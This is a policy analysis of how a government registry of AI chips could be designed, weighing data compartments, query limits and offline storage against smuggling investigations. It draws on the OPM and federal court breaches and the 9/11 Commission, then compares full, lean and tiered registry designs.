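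With 20,000 movement records a month, the linking table would gain 240,000 lines a year, and the agency would have to decide how long to keep them. If it deleted each line after two years, analysts could still study how chips moved between regions in older transfers, but nobody could tell which company those transfers belonged to.

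## Dividing the registry into compartments

Storing owners' names apart from addresses splits a registry in two. The agency that runs it could divide it into many more compartments, each requiring separate access. A thief who broke into one of 20 equal compartments would get 5 percent of the records. But if the same administrator passwords open all 20, the compartments offer much less protection, and adding more soon stops helping. Compartments also hinder inspectors, because smuggled chips move between regions and the evidence ends up in several of them.

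### Where to divide the data

Dividing by region suits inspectors who work in one part of the world. If the example registry had a compartment for each of its 20 regions, someone who stole the login of an official in Malaysia would learn nothing about sites in Brazil. However, the thief would get complete entries for the official's region, and some regions have more chips than others. If ten regions had one large site each and the other sites were evenly spread, those ten compartments would cover about 75,000 chips each and the rest about 25,000, so a spy who could choose a compartment would pick one of the larger ones.

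An agency could instead divide the registry by field, with addresses in one compartment, serial numbers in another, and transfers and contacts in two more. A theft from one compartment would then expose only one kind of data, but for the whole world, so all 500 addresses could still leak at once. An inspector preparing a visit would also need access to several compartments.

Dividing the registry by sensitivity puts the most dangerous records, such as the counts and addresses of the ten large sites and the list of owners under investigation, in a small compartment with the strictest security. The agency can tolerate more inconvenience there because few people need those records. But officials have to decide in advance which records are dangerous, and they may get it wrong.

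Whichever division the agency chooses, each compartment needs its own administrators and network as well as separate logins. Administrators, who maintain the computers, can often copy everything on them, and an intruder on one computer could directly attack others on the same network.

Many organizations have concentrated on keeping intruders out of the network as a whole. CSIS's *Never Trust, Always Verify* compares this approach to a castle whose guards check visitors at the gate but then let them walk around freely. The US government's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* rejects this approach and calls for continual checks on every user and device, including those already inside.

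### The theft of US personnel records

The 2014 and 2015 breaches of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, illustrate the danger of weak internal barriers. Hackers stole the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees and background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of those 21.5 million, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. According to Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015), about 3.6 million people were in both groups, so the breaches affected about 22.1 million people in total.

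The main official inquiry was a year-long investigation by the Republican staff of a House committee. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) summarizes its timeline. The attackers entered the network in July 2012 and first took manuals and descriptions of OPM's computer systems. They copied the background records in July and August 2014, the personnel files in December 2014, and 5.6 million people's fingerprints in March 2015. The inquiry found that the attackers, once inside, "were able to move throughout OPM's network" (quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Congress to Bureaucrats*).

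OPM paid the Department of the Interior to store the personnel files in Interior's data center. At a hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Cybersecurity* (2015), Interior's chief information officer, Sylvia Burns, explained that the attackers used the login of an OPM user with special privileges to enter the data center through a trusted connection between the two organizations. The connection was encrypted, but encryption doesn't stop someone with a valid login. Keeping the files in another department's building had therefore added little protection.

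Investigators found no evidence that the attackers took any of Interior's own data from the same data center. The barriers between customers may have worked, or the attackers may have wanted only OPM's files.

It is hard to say how much smaller the loss would have been with better separation. A barrier around only the personnel files would have kept just 600,000 people out of the breach entirely, because the other 3.6 million people in those files were also in the background files. Dividing the background records themselves could have helped far more.

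The inquiry emphasized weak logins at least as much. At the time, 99 percent of users needed only a password, and investigators concluded that requiring a second form of identification could have significantly delayed or reduced the theft. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, rejected the report because he thought it neglected the role of contractors. Nextgov reports that the attackers had used a contractor's login to disguise their first movements into the network. On either account, the attackers got in with stolen logins and could reach so much because the internal barriers were weak.

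OPM also had too few records of what the attackers did. It began logging traffic in and out of the background investigation system only in March 2014, so nobody will ever know everything they took in the roughly 17 months before then. A compute registry would need a separate log for each compartment, stored where that compartment's administrators couldn't alter it. Otherwise, after a breach of one compartment, the agency might have to assume the thief had copied all 20.

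The intruders who breached OPM also stole manuals, which the House inquiry called a road map to OPM's systems. A case study by ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, also mentions the theft. A registry's network diagrams and lists of administrators would help a thief in the same way, so they belong in a guarded compartment of their own.

### Why more compartments soon stop helping

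Suppose that a registry has k equal compartments and that a fraction s of breaches reach administrator credentials shared by all of them. Those breaches expose everything, while the others expose one compartment. The expected share of records exposed in a breach is

E = s + (1 − s)/k.

With 20 compartments and no shared credentials, E is 5 percent. If 30 percent of breaches reach shared credentials, E is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5 percent. The 30 percent here and the 10 percent in the last column below are invented figures.

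| Compartments | Expected share exposed if 30% of breaches reach shared credentials | Expected share exposed if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 65% | 55% |
| 5 | 44% | 28% |
| 10 | 37% | 19% |
| 20 | 33.5% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 30.7% | 10.9% |

The shared credentials account for 30 of the 33.5 percentage points. Doubling the number of compartments to 40 would reduce the expected share by less than two points, while halving the chance of reaching the shared credentials would reduce it by about 14. The expected share would be lower with five compartments and a 10 percent chance of reaching those credentials than with a thousand compartments and a 30 percent chance.

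Intruders know that administrators are the best target. The OPM attackers installed software that records keystrokes on database administrators' computers, according to the inquiry's timeline, as reported by Krebs on Security (2016).

Giving every compartment its own administrators removes the shared credentials but requires trusting more people. Suppose each administrator has a 1 percent chance per year of taking a bribe or having a password stolen. If two administrators run the whole registry, the chance that everything is exposed is about 2 percent a year. With two for each of 20 compartments, there are 40 administrators, and the chance that at least one fails is 33 percent a year, although each failure exposes only 5 percent of the records. The expected loss is about 2 percent of the registry per year in both cases. Separate administrators would therefore replace a rare disaster with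 more frequent small leaks, which is probably better for a registry whose full contents would be valuable to a foreign state.

Each compartment also needs maintenance. OPM's inspector general, Patrick McFarland, told senators that 11 of the agency's 47 computer systems were operating without a valid security authorization in 2014, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Under Attack* (2016). An agency that struggled to maintain one database might neglect some of 20 compartments.

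Compartments are also less useful if nobody notices an intruder. Someone who got into a new compartment every month would have all 20 in less than two years. The OPM attackers' last known theft came 32 months after they entered the network.

### Restricting what a login can do

An agency can also restrict what people may do inside a compartment they are allowed to use.

| Measure | Effect on an outsider with a stolen login | Effect on a dishonest employee |
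|---|---|---|
| Query limit | Slows copying and allows time to notice it | Slows copying, but the employee may know which entries to take first |
| Ban on bulk export | Prevents downloading a whole table with the ordinary software | Leaves the employee able to photograph the screen |
| Two-person approval | Requires control of a second account | Requires an accomplice or a careless colleague |
| Offline storage | Blocks access over the network | Works only if the employee can't enter the room |

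Query limits protect long tables much better than short ones. If each login could open 20 entries a day, a thief would need 137 years to copy the example registry's million serial numbers, but only 25 days to copy its 500 site entries. Copying the entries for the ten large sites would take less than a day. Someone with five stolen logins could copy the whole site table in five days, so the agency would also need to limit total queries across all logins.

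A limit of 20 lookups per day would rarely affect honest inspectors. A program that checked 250 random chips a month would need about 12 lookups per working day. If customs officers found a crate of 500 smuggled chips, however, they would have to look up all of them at once, and a second official could approve an exception to the limit.

A ban on bulk export works only if it also covers administrators and backup copies, because both bypass the ordinary search screen. After its data breach, OPM installed software that stops sensitive data such as Social Security numbers from leaving its network without authorization, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016).

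Two-person approval reduces the risk from administrators more than any of the other measures, because one bribe or stolen password is no longer enough to get at the records. If each of two people had an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that both would be is one in 10,000. The two chances are seldom independent, though, because an intruder who controlled the system that checks passwords could impersonate both people, and a busy official may approve whatever a trusted colleague sends. Each approver should at least have a separate physical security key and see exactly which records the other is requesting.

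Young-Sae Song, an executive at a security company, told TechNewsWorld that zero trust is impossible to achieve because somebody always has to be trusted with "the keys to the kingdom". Two-person approval still requires trusting people, but no one person has all the keys.

### Paper filings in the US federal courts

The federal courts took a more drastic step in January 2021, after hackers compromised SolarWinds network software that many government agencies used. The courts were investigating an apparent breach of their own electronic filing system. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021) announced that the courts would accept "highly sensitive documents" only on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive, and would store them on a computer with no connection to the filing system.

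Most sealed documents stayed online. The announcement suggested that courts could continue to use the electronic system for presentence reports, many sealed civil filings and, in most criminal cases, documents about a defendant's cooperation. Some of these could be very useful to a criminal organization looking for informants. But moving every sealed document offline would have been much more work, and the courts already expected the narrower rule to be a burden.

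In August 2025, U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* (2025) disclosed "recent escalated cyberattacks" on the judiciary's case management system. A person familiar with the attack said it targeted weaknesses similar to those from 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025). The intruders reportedly reached sealed national security cases. At least 14 courts changed their procedures in 2025, ten of them between late July and mid-August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases*. One of these courts, the Southern District of Florida, ordered lawyers to file sealed criminal documents on paper.

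That order suggests that the 2021 dividing line left too much online. A seal keeps the public from reading a document, but an intruder who controls the filing system can still read it. Intruders can't read a paper file over a network, but the public reports don't establish exactly what they took, so it's unclear how much the 2021 rule protected.

In *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* (2025), Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology dates the intrusions to at least 2020 and identifies balancing confidentiality with availability as one of the difficulties they raise. The offline rule may even have made a weak system easier to tolerate, since the most sensitive records were supposedly kept elsewhere.

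For a compute registry, offline storage suits data that officials seldom need in a hurry. The entries for the ten large sites are an obvious choice, because there are few of them and query limits can't protect them. An official could update them by hand once a month. Serial numbers should probably stay online for urgent customs checks. Thumb drives need care, since they can carry malicious software into the isolated computer or stolen data out of it.

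### What inspectors could miss

Compartments slow investigations that cross them. Suppose an officer finds an H100 in Shenzhen and wants to know who last registered it. If the registry has a compartment for each region, the serial number does not show which one to search. Searching them one at a time would take 10.5 requests on average. If the chip had passed through three regions, the officer would then need transfer records from all three. If each request took two days to approve, as requests for drone owners' names typically did, getting those records one after another would take another six days.

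Dividing the registry can also cause staff to miss a violation entirely, which is more serious than a delay. Suppose an owner reports sending 350 chips from one region to another, but ships them to a forbidden buyer instead. The first compartment shows that the chips have left. The second has no record of their arrival, but its staff were not expecting any. Each compartment looks correct on its own, so the staff of neither one notice that the chips are missing.

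Other patterns would be just as hard to see from inside one compartment. A shell company could buy 300 chips in each of five regions, staying below a 1,000-chip limit in every region while acquiring 1,500 in total. A smuggler could copy a real chip's serial number onto a dummy and register the same number in two regions. Inspectors in each region would find a plausible entry and a label that matched it.

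#### The 9/11 Commission's findings

The best-known evidence that barriers between files can hide a pattern comes from the commission that investigated the September 11, 2001, attacks. According to its 2004 report, the CIA learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001.

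Offices of the same agency also failed to share information, which is closer to the situation of a registry with regional compartments. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. The next month, agents in Minneapolis who had not seen the warning arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking.

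The commission criticized "need to know" rules, which let people see secrets only if their work requires it. These rules assume that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The Minneapolis agents could not ask for a memo they didn't know existed, and an official who sees only one region's chips would be in the same position.

The comparison has limits. Many of the failures had less to do with locked files than with officials who misunderstood the legal rules on sharing, had too much other work or assumed that someone else was handling the problem. An analyst also had to recognize that clues scattered through free text belonged together, whereas a computer can match serial numbers in two compartments without that insight. The commission was also examining a disaster to which too little sharing had contributed, so its findings can't show how many leaks the same barriers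 had prevented.

Wider sharing later created its own dangers. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 diplomatic cables copied from a government network that a very large number of people could access. Most of those people didn't need to download the whole collection, and they could still have searched it under a query limit.

### A small index

The 9/11 Commission recommended a network in which analysts could discover that information existed, see a basic version of it and request the details, with a record of who had asked. A compute registry could do something similar with a small index covering all the compartments. For each chip, the index would hold a code for the serial number, the name of the compartment that holds the full entry, and the date of any move still in progress. It would not list owners, addresses or contacts.

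An officer with a stray chip would then need two requests, one to the index and one to the right compartment, instead of up to 20. The agency could also search the index every night for serial numbers that appear in two regions and for chips that have been in transit for more than 30 days. This would expose the copied serial number and the 350 chips that never arrived.

The courts' arrangement is similar. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Highly Sensitive Documents May Not Be Filed on CM/ECF* (2021), a highly sensitive document goes to the clerk's office on paper, but the online list of filings shows that it exists. A judge can find it, but an intruder can also see that the case includes a highly sensitive filing.

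An index of chips would reveal more than that, because a thief could count the entries for each compartment to work out the total number of chips in every region, such as the 73,000 in the example region. Monthly copies would show which regions were growing. Like hashed addresses, the codes would need protection against guessing, so the agency should calculate them with a secret key kept on a separate device.

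This index would still miss the shell company with 300 chips in each of five regions. Finding it would require an owner's code in every entry, and the index would then show how many chips each owner had in each region. A competitor could probably recognize the largest companies from those numbers alone. It would be safer for the compartments to send each owner's monthly totals to an isolated computer. Like the linking office, this computer could report only the owners above the limit, and it would then erase the other owners' totals.

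The index's connections to the compartments may be more dangerous than its contents. If the index could log in to every compartment to collect updates, an intruder who took it over could do the same, just as the OPM attackers used a trusted connection to reach Interior's data center. If such an index raised from 30 to 40 percent the share of breaches that expose every record, the expected share of records exposed would rise from 33.5 to 43 percent, more than with only ten compartments and no index.

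To avoid this, the compartments should send updates to the index, which should have no way to log in to them. The agency should also periodically rebuild the index from the compartments' records and compare the two versions. Otherwise a smuggler who bribed someone to delete 350 lines from the index could hide the missing chips from the nightly search.

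## Three registry designs compared

A government building a compute registry would have to make all of these choices together, and some of them undo others, as three complete designs for the example registry show. The full ledger keeps everything in one database. The lean registry keeps very little, so it has the least to steal, but it cannot trace a smuggled chip. The tiered registry keeps almost as much as the full ledger, but in separate compartments. It can do nearly everything the full ledger can, though it takes a few days longer, and an outside thief would get much less from it. It offers little protection against an insider whose credentials open every compartment.

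### What each design holds

The full ledger lists every chip's serial number, owner and street address, along with every transfer since it left the factory, and keeps these records permanently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a centralized, tamper-resistant database close to this design, covering serial numbers, ownership history, declared uses and all transfers between organizations or across borders.

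The lean registry lists only the 100 sites with more than 1,000 chips. Each entry gives the owner, a contact, a region and a tenfold range for the number of chips. It omits serial numbers, addresses and past transfers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions a similar threshold of 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s, for a registry of data centers.

The tiered registry covers all 500 sites. Its main database holds a random code and a region for each site. For each chip, it holds a region and a code that a secure device computes from the serial number with a secret key. It also holds the date, regions and a new code for every transfer in the past two years. One compartment holds addresses, a second holds serial numbers and links each chip to its site and transfers, and a third holds the names and contacts behind the codes. Officials may open only the entries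 that an approved case requires.

| Test | Full ledger | Lean registry | Tiered registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a chip found abroad | Owner and full history in one search | No result | Owner within days, plus two years of history |
| Drawing random inspections | Any chip or site | Listed sites only, and small losses go unseen | Any chip or site |
| Adding up one owner's chips | Exact total | Wide range, or nothing for small sites | Exact total, once a month |
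| Outsider copies the main database | Gets everything | Gets 100 named holdings by region and range | Gets regional totals and movements without names |
| Insider has broad credentials | Gets everything | Gets the same 100 holdings | Gets nearly everything |

### Tracing a chip found abroad

An officer who finds an H100 in Shenzhen can look up its serial number in the full ledger and see every registered owner within seconds. If the last owner's address turns out to be an empty office, the officer can go directly to the distributor that supplied that owner.

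The lean registry has no serial numbers, so the officer would have to ask the manufacturer who bought the chip. American investigators already rely on such records. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Members of Congress want to know whether Megaspeed's chips reached China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he did not believe the company diverted any. A manufacturer's records are a poor substitute for a registry in that they show only the first sale, while chips often pass through server makers and cloud companies before anyone smuggles them.

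With the tiered registry, the officer would compute the chip's code and immediately learn which region it should be in. Finding the owner would require approval to search the serial number compartment and then the owners' compartment. If each approval took two days, as requests for drone owners' names typically did, the officer would wait four days, or two if a single approval covered both searches. That delay would be acceptable in most smuggling investigations, but a customs officer with a crate at an airport would need an emergency procedure. Keeping transfer records for two years would preserve about 86 percent of those that investigators need, assuming, as before, that they take a year on average to discover a violation.

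### Drawing random inspections

The full ledger and the tiered registry support random checks equally well. With either one, inspectors who checked 3,000 chips would have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing. In the tiered registry, a computer would pick 3,000 chip codes, and officials would open only the records containing those chips' serial numbers and their owners' contact details.

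Over time, though, these checks would reveal most of the owners. The chance that the sample includes at least one chip from an owner with 350 of the million chips is 1 − (1 − 0.00035)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 65 percent. Inspectors would therefore learn the names of about 78 of the 120 owners with a single small site, and almost all of the 80 larger owners. If inspectors kept their case files, a thief could get most of the owners' names from those files without opening the compartment that holds the full list.

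Inspectors using the lean registry could choose only from the 100 listed sites, and would have to ask for the address before each visit. They could also miss large losses. If smugglers took 3,500 chips from one medium site, the remaining 500 would be well below the bottom of the recorded range, and inspectors who visited half the listed sites would have an even chance of finding the shortfall. If the smugglers instead took 1,750 chips from each of two medium sites, both counts would stay within their recorded ranges, and inspectors could visit every site without finding anything wrong.

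Serial numbers also help inspectors once they are inside a data center. Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let inspectors examine certain boxes in its data centers (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A company may drop a customer over an impression like that, but a government would need more evidence to bring a case. With a list of the site's serial numbers, inspectors could identify which chips remain unaccounted for when a box stays shut.

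### Adding up one owner's chips

In the earlier example of a firm with 4,200 chips spread over 12 small sites, a search of the full ledger would give the exact total. The lean registry would list none of the sites, so the firm would appear to own no chips.

Even for larger sites, the lean registry's totals would be vague, although the regulator would know which company to ask. If an owner has 12,000 chips across three medium sites, the recorded ranges would add up to between 3,000 and 30,000. At the speeds assumed earlier, 3,000 chips are slightly too few to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, while 30,000 could almost reach 10²⁶.

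In the tiered registry, the office that holds the owners' names could add up each owner's chips every month, using site counts from the serial number compartment. The regulator would learn that the firm had 4,200 chips without seeing any addresses or smaller owners' totals. Shell companies could hide the firm's total in all three designs.

### What two kinds of thief would get

An outsider who copied the full ledger would get 500 addresses, a million serial numbers and, after five years, 1.2 million transfer records. The lean registry would give them only 100 entries, but each would name a company. In the example region, a competitor would learn from those entries who owned the large site and the four medium ones, and roughly how big each was.

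The tiered registry's main database would show only that the region had 25 sites and 73,000 chips. A competitor would therefore gain less from it than from the lean registry, although the tiered registry as a whole holds far more data. A foreign state might gain more from the tiered registry's main database, because it gives an exact regional total, whereas the lean registry's ranges for the five listed sites add up to between 14,000 and 140,000 chips.

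Someone who stole a copy of the tiered registry's main database every month would learn more than someone who stole it once, because they could see 350 chip codes disappear from one region and appear in another. The agency could prevent this by changing the secret key each month, which would give every chip a new code.

The lean registry is clearly the best of the three against an insider because it holds the least data to steal. An administrator with access to every compartment of the tiered registry could use the site codes to reassemble the entries in minutes, and would lack only the transfers older than two years. If 10 percent of breaches (an invented figure) exposed such credentials, the tiered registry would lose all the data it holds in one breach out of ten, while the full ledger would lose all of its data in every breach. Requiring two people to approve access would make a complete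 loss rarer without reducing the damage it causes.

### How the choices interact

A registry gains little from recording chip counts as ranges if it also keeps serial numbers for each site, because a thief can count the serial numbers. Removing them makes the ranges effective but ends checks on individual chips. Attaching serial numbers to owners instead of sites helps only partly, because for the 120 owners with one small site, the owner's chip total is also the site's exact count.

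If the site codes changed every month, only the office that holds the names could calculate owners' totals. Any threshold based on those totals would then depend on that office too.

Short retention removes history needed for tracing, which matters more if the registry has no serial numbers. Three months of history preserves 22 percent of the needed records when the average delay before discovery is 12 months, and 63 percent if frequent random checks cut that delay to three months. But inspectors can't check random chips without serial numbers, so a registry that omits them would need a longer history. That history would also be less useful, because nobody could tell which transfers involved a particular chip.

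Other choices overlap in which sites they protect. Recording regions instead of addresses mainly protects small sites, which the lean registry already leaves out. Of the 100 sites that remain, the ten large ones are hard to hide, so recording regions mostly benefits the 90 medium sites, while inspectors lose the addresses of all 100.

### What each task can do without

The table treats each choice as the only change to a full ledger. Where a cell is marked "nothing", a designer could reduce exposure without weakening that task.

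| Choice | Cost to tracing | Cost to random inspections | Cost to owners' totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region instead of address | Nothing | Nothing if owners send in chips; warning before visits | Nothing |
| Exact counts without serial numbers | No trace | Borrowed chips pass | Nothing |
| Ranges without serial numbers | No trace | Large losses pass | Vague totals |
| No sites under 1,000 chips | No trace for 140,000 chips | No checks on those chips | Small sites missing |
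| Three months of transfers | Most earlier history | Nothing | Nothing |
| Owners' names in a separate file | Short delay | Short delay | Nothing if the office holding the names adds them up |

An export control registry can most easily omit addresses, while a registry for overseeing training can more easily omit serial numbers. A government that used one registry for both purposes would lose most of this reduction in data, because each purpose requires a field that the other does not.

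### Arguments for detailed registration

The best argument for a detailed registry is that a government can later delete a record it turns out not to need, but may never find a chip it failed to record. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the option of restraining AI if advanced hardware becomes too difficult to track. It urges them to identify existing stockpiles, at home and abroad, and says spreading chips among many small owners would make later control much harder.

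*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that training a model across many separate sites is less efficient than using one cluster and so takes more chips, which makes a registry covering most of the world's chips hard to evade this way. If splitting up a run halved its efficiency, reaching 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would take about 6,400 chips instead of 3,200. The lean registry omits 140,000 chips, enough for 21 such runs at once, while the other two designs omit none.

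This is a strong argument against a high listing threshold, but it doesn't show that the government needs to put everything in one database, since the tiered registry covers the same chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* stresses that its database would be tamper-resistant, which would stop a smuggler from changing an entry but would not stop a spy from reading it. The paper also says the database would identify violations in nearly real time. Even a complete database contains only what people have entered, so the speed of detection would depend on how promptly owners report and how often inspectors check.

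Older, unregistered chips are a problem for every design. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that newer training methods can combine different kinds of chips. An evader could therefore add old, unregistered chips to registered ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing. This is a reason to start the registry early and to ask owners to register the chips they already have.

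Making a list of new chips should be much easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounting system for nuclear material and notes that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometers. A registry could start with those factories. Keeping records after the first sale is harder. The nuclear comparison also supports restraint in what a registry collects at that stage, because the IAEA's template limits the agency to the minimum information it needs.

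In the United States, supporters argue mainly from experience with smugglers. In a March 2026 letter on the website of Senator Cotton's office, sponsors of the Chip Security Act argue that the methods of concealment in past cases show the need for "more modern, creative solutions". They want location verification for exported chips but concede that no tool is foolproof. Such checks would make a registry more accurate, but they don't determine how much detail it should keep.

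### Arguments for a limited registry

Supporters of a limited registry think the government can get most of the benefit while recording much less. Sastry and colleagues suggest leaving out chips and volumes that raise privacy concerns, and say policymakers should answer the privacy questions before they set up a registry. The case for leaving out small holdings is persuasive if the goal is to oversee the largest training runs, because very few people own 1,000 H100s and nobody with a single chip could come close to the legal limits.

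Export control officers would reply that smugglers will buy whatever chips the registry leaves out. One answer is to leave out fields instead of owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied countries give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its transfers and ownership from factory to destruction. The countries would share only limited, aggregated information about data centers and cloud computing. This would keep chips traceable and much of the site data out of the shared system, although each country would presumably still hold the details behind its totals.

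*The Closing Window* suggests limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from cloud companies instead. With fewer small owners, a short list would cover nearly every chip. The limits would disadvantage universities and small firms that have good reasons to own their hardware. Regulators would also need to know who was renting, so some of the sensitive information would move from the registry into cloud companies' customer records.

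CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* takes a middle position on the American bill. It notes that the draft it examined excluded consumer hardware and postponed more intrusive measures, such as collecting data on how chips operate, until further study, but it warns that poorly calibrated rules could erode the trust on which American dominance in chips depends. Supporters of detailed tracking could fairly answer that widespread smuggling also damages trust, at least among the officials who decide whether to allow exports.

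### Opposition to compulsory tracking

Nvidia's main public objection is to controls inside the chip. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that any built-in way to disable a chip remotely would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993, which gave officials a way to get the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says the mere existence of government access made people trust it less.

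An ordinary registry would not give anyone control over a chip. A thief who stole the full ledger could learn where a data center was but could not switch it off. Still, Nvidia's warning about single points of failure applies fairly well to a database that contains everything. It applies much less to the lean registry, and how well it applies to the tiered one depends on whether anyone holds credentials to all the compartments.

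A separate objection concerns foreign customers. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would suggest growing American control over the chips and raise doubts about their security, reliability and privacy. A Malaysian company might reasonably dislike having its address and chip count in a US government file. Recording only its country and a contact would be less intrusive, and a law could limit which officials may see more detail. Neither would fully reassure a customer who distrusts the US government, though that customer might also distrust a US chipmaker.

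The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private view is more encouraging than the industry's public statements, but he said the company's representatives never put anything in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry's doubts are mainly about checking locations automatically. A registry that relied on owners' reports and random inspections could work even for data centers with no internet connection.

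When Nvidia published its objection, it favored optional software under the customer's control. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Three days after Nvidia announced that requirement, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government. The requirement makes tracking compulsory for some customers, by contract instead of by law. It does not reverse Nvidia's position on kill switches, since the software reports on chips and Nvidia has not said that it disables them.

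The software assesses whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia therefore needs a record of where each customer's chips are supposed to be. A law creating a public registry could set how long officials may keep such a record and who may read it. In a private registry, Nvidia largely makes those decisions unless customers negotiate limits or a government imposes them.
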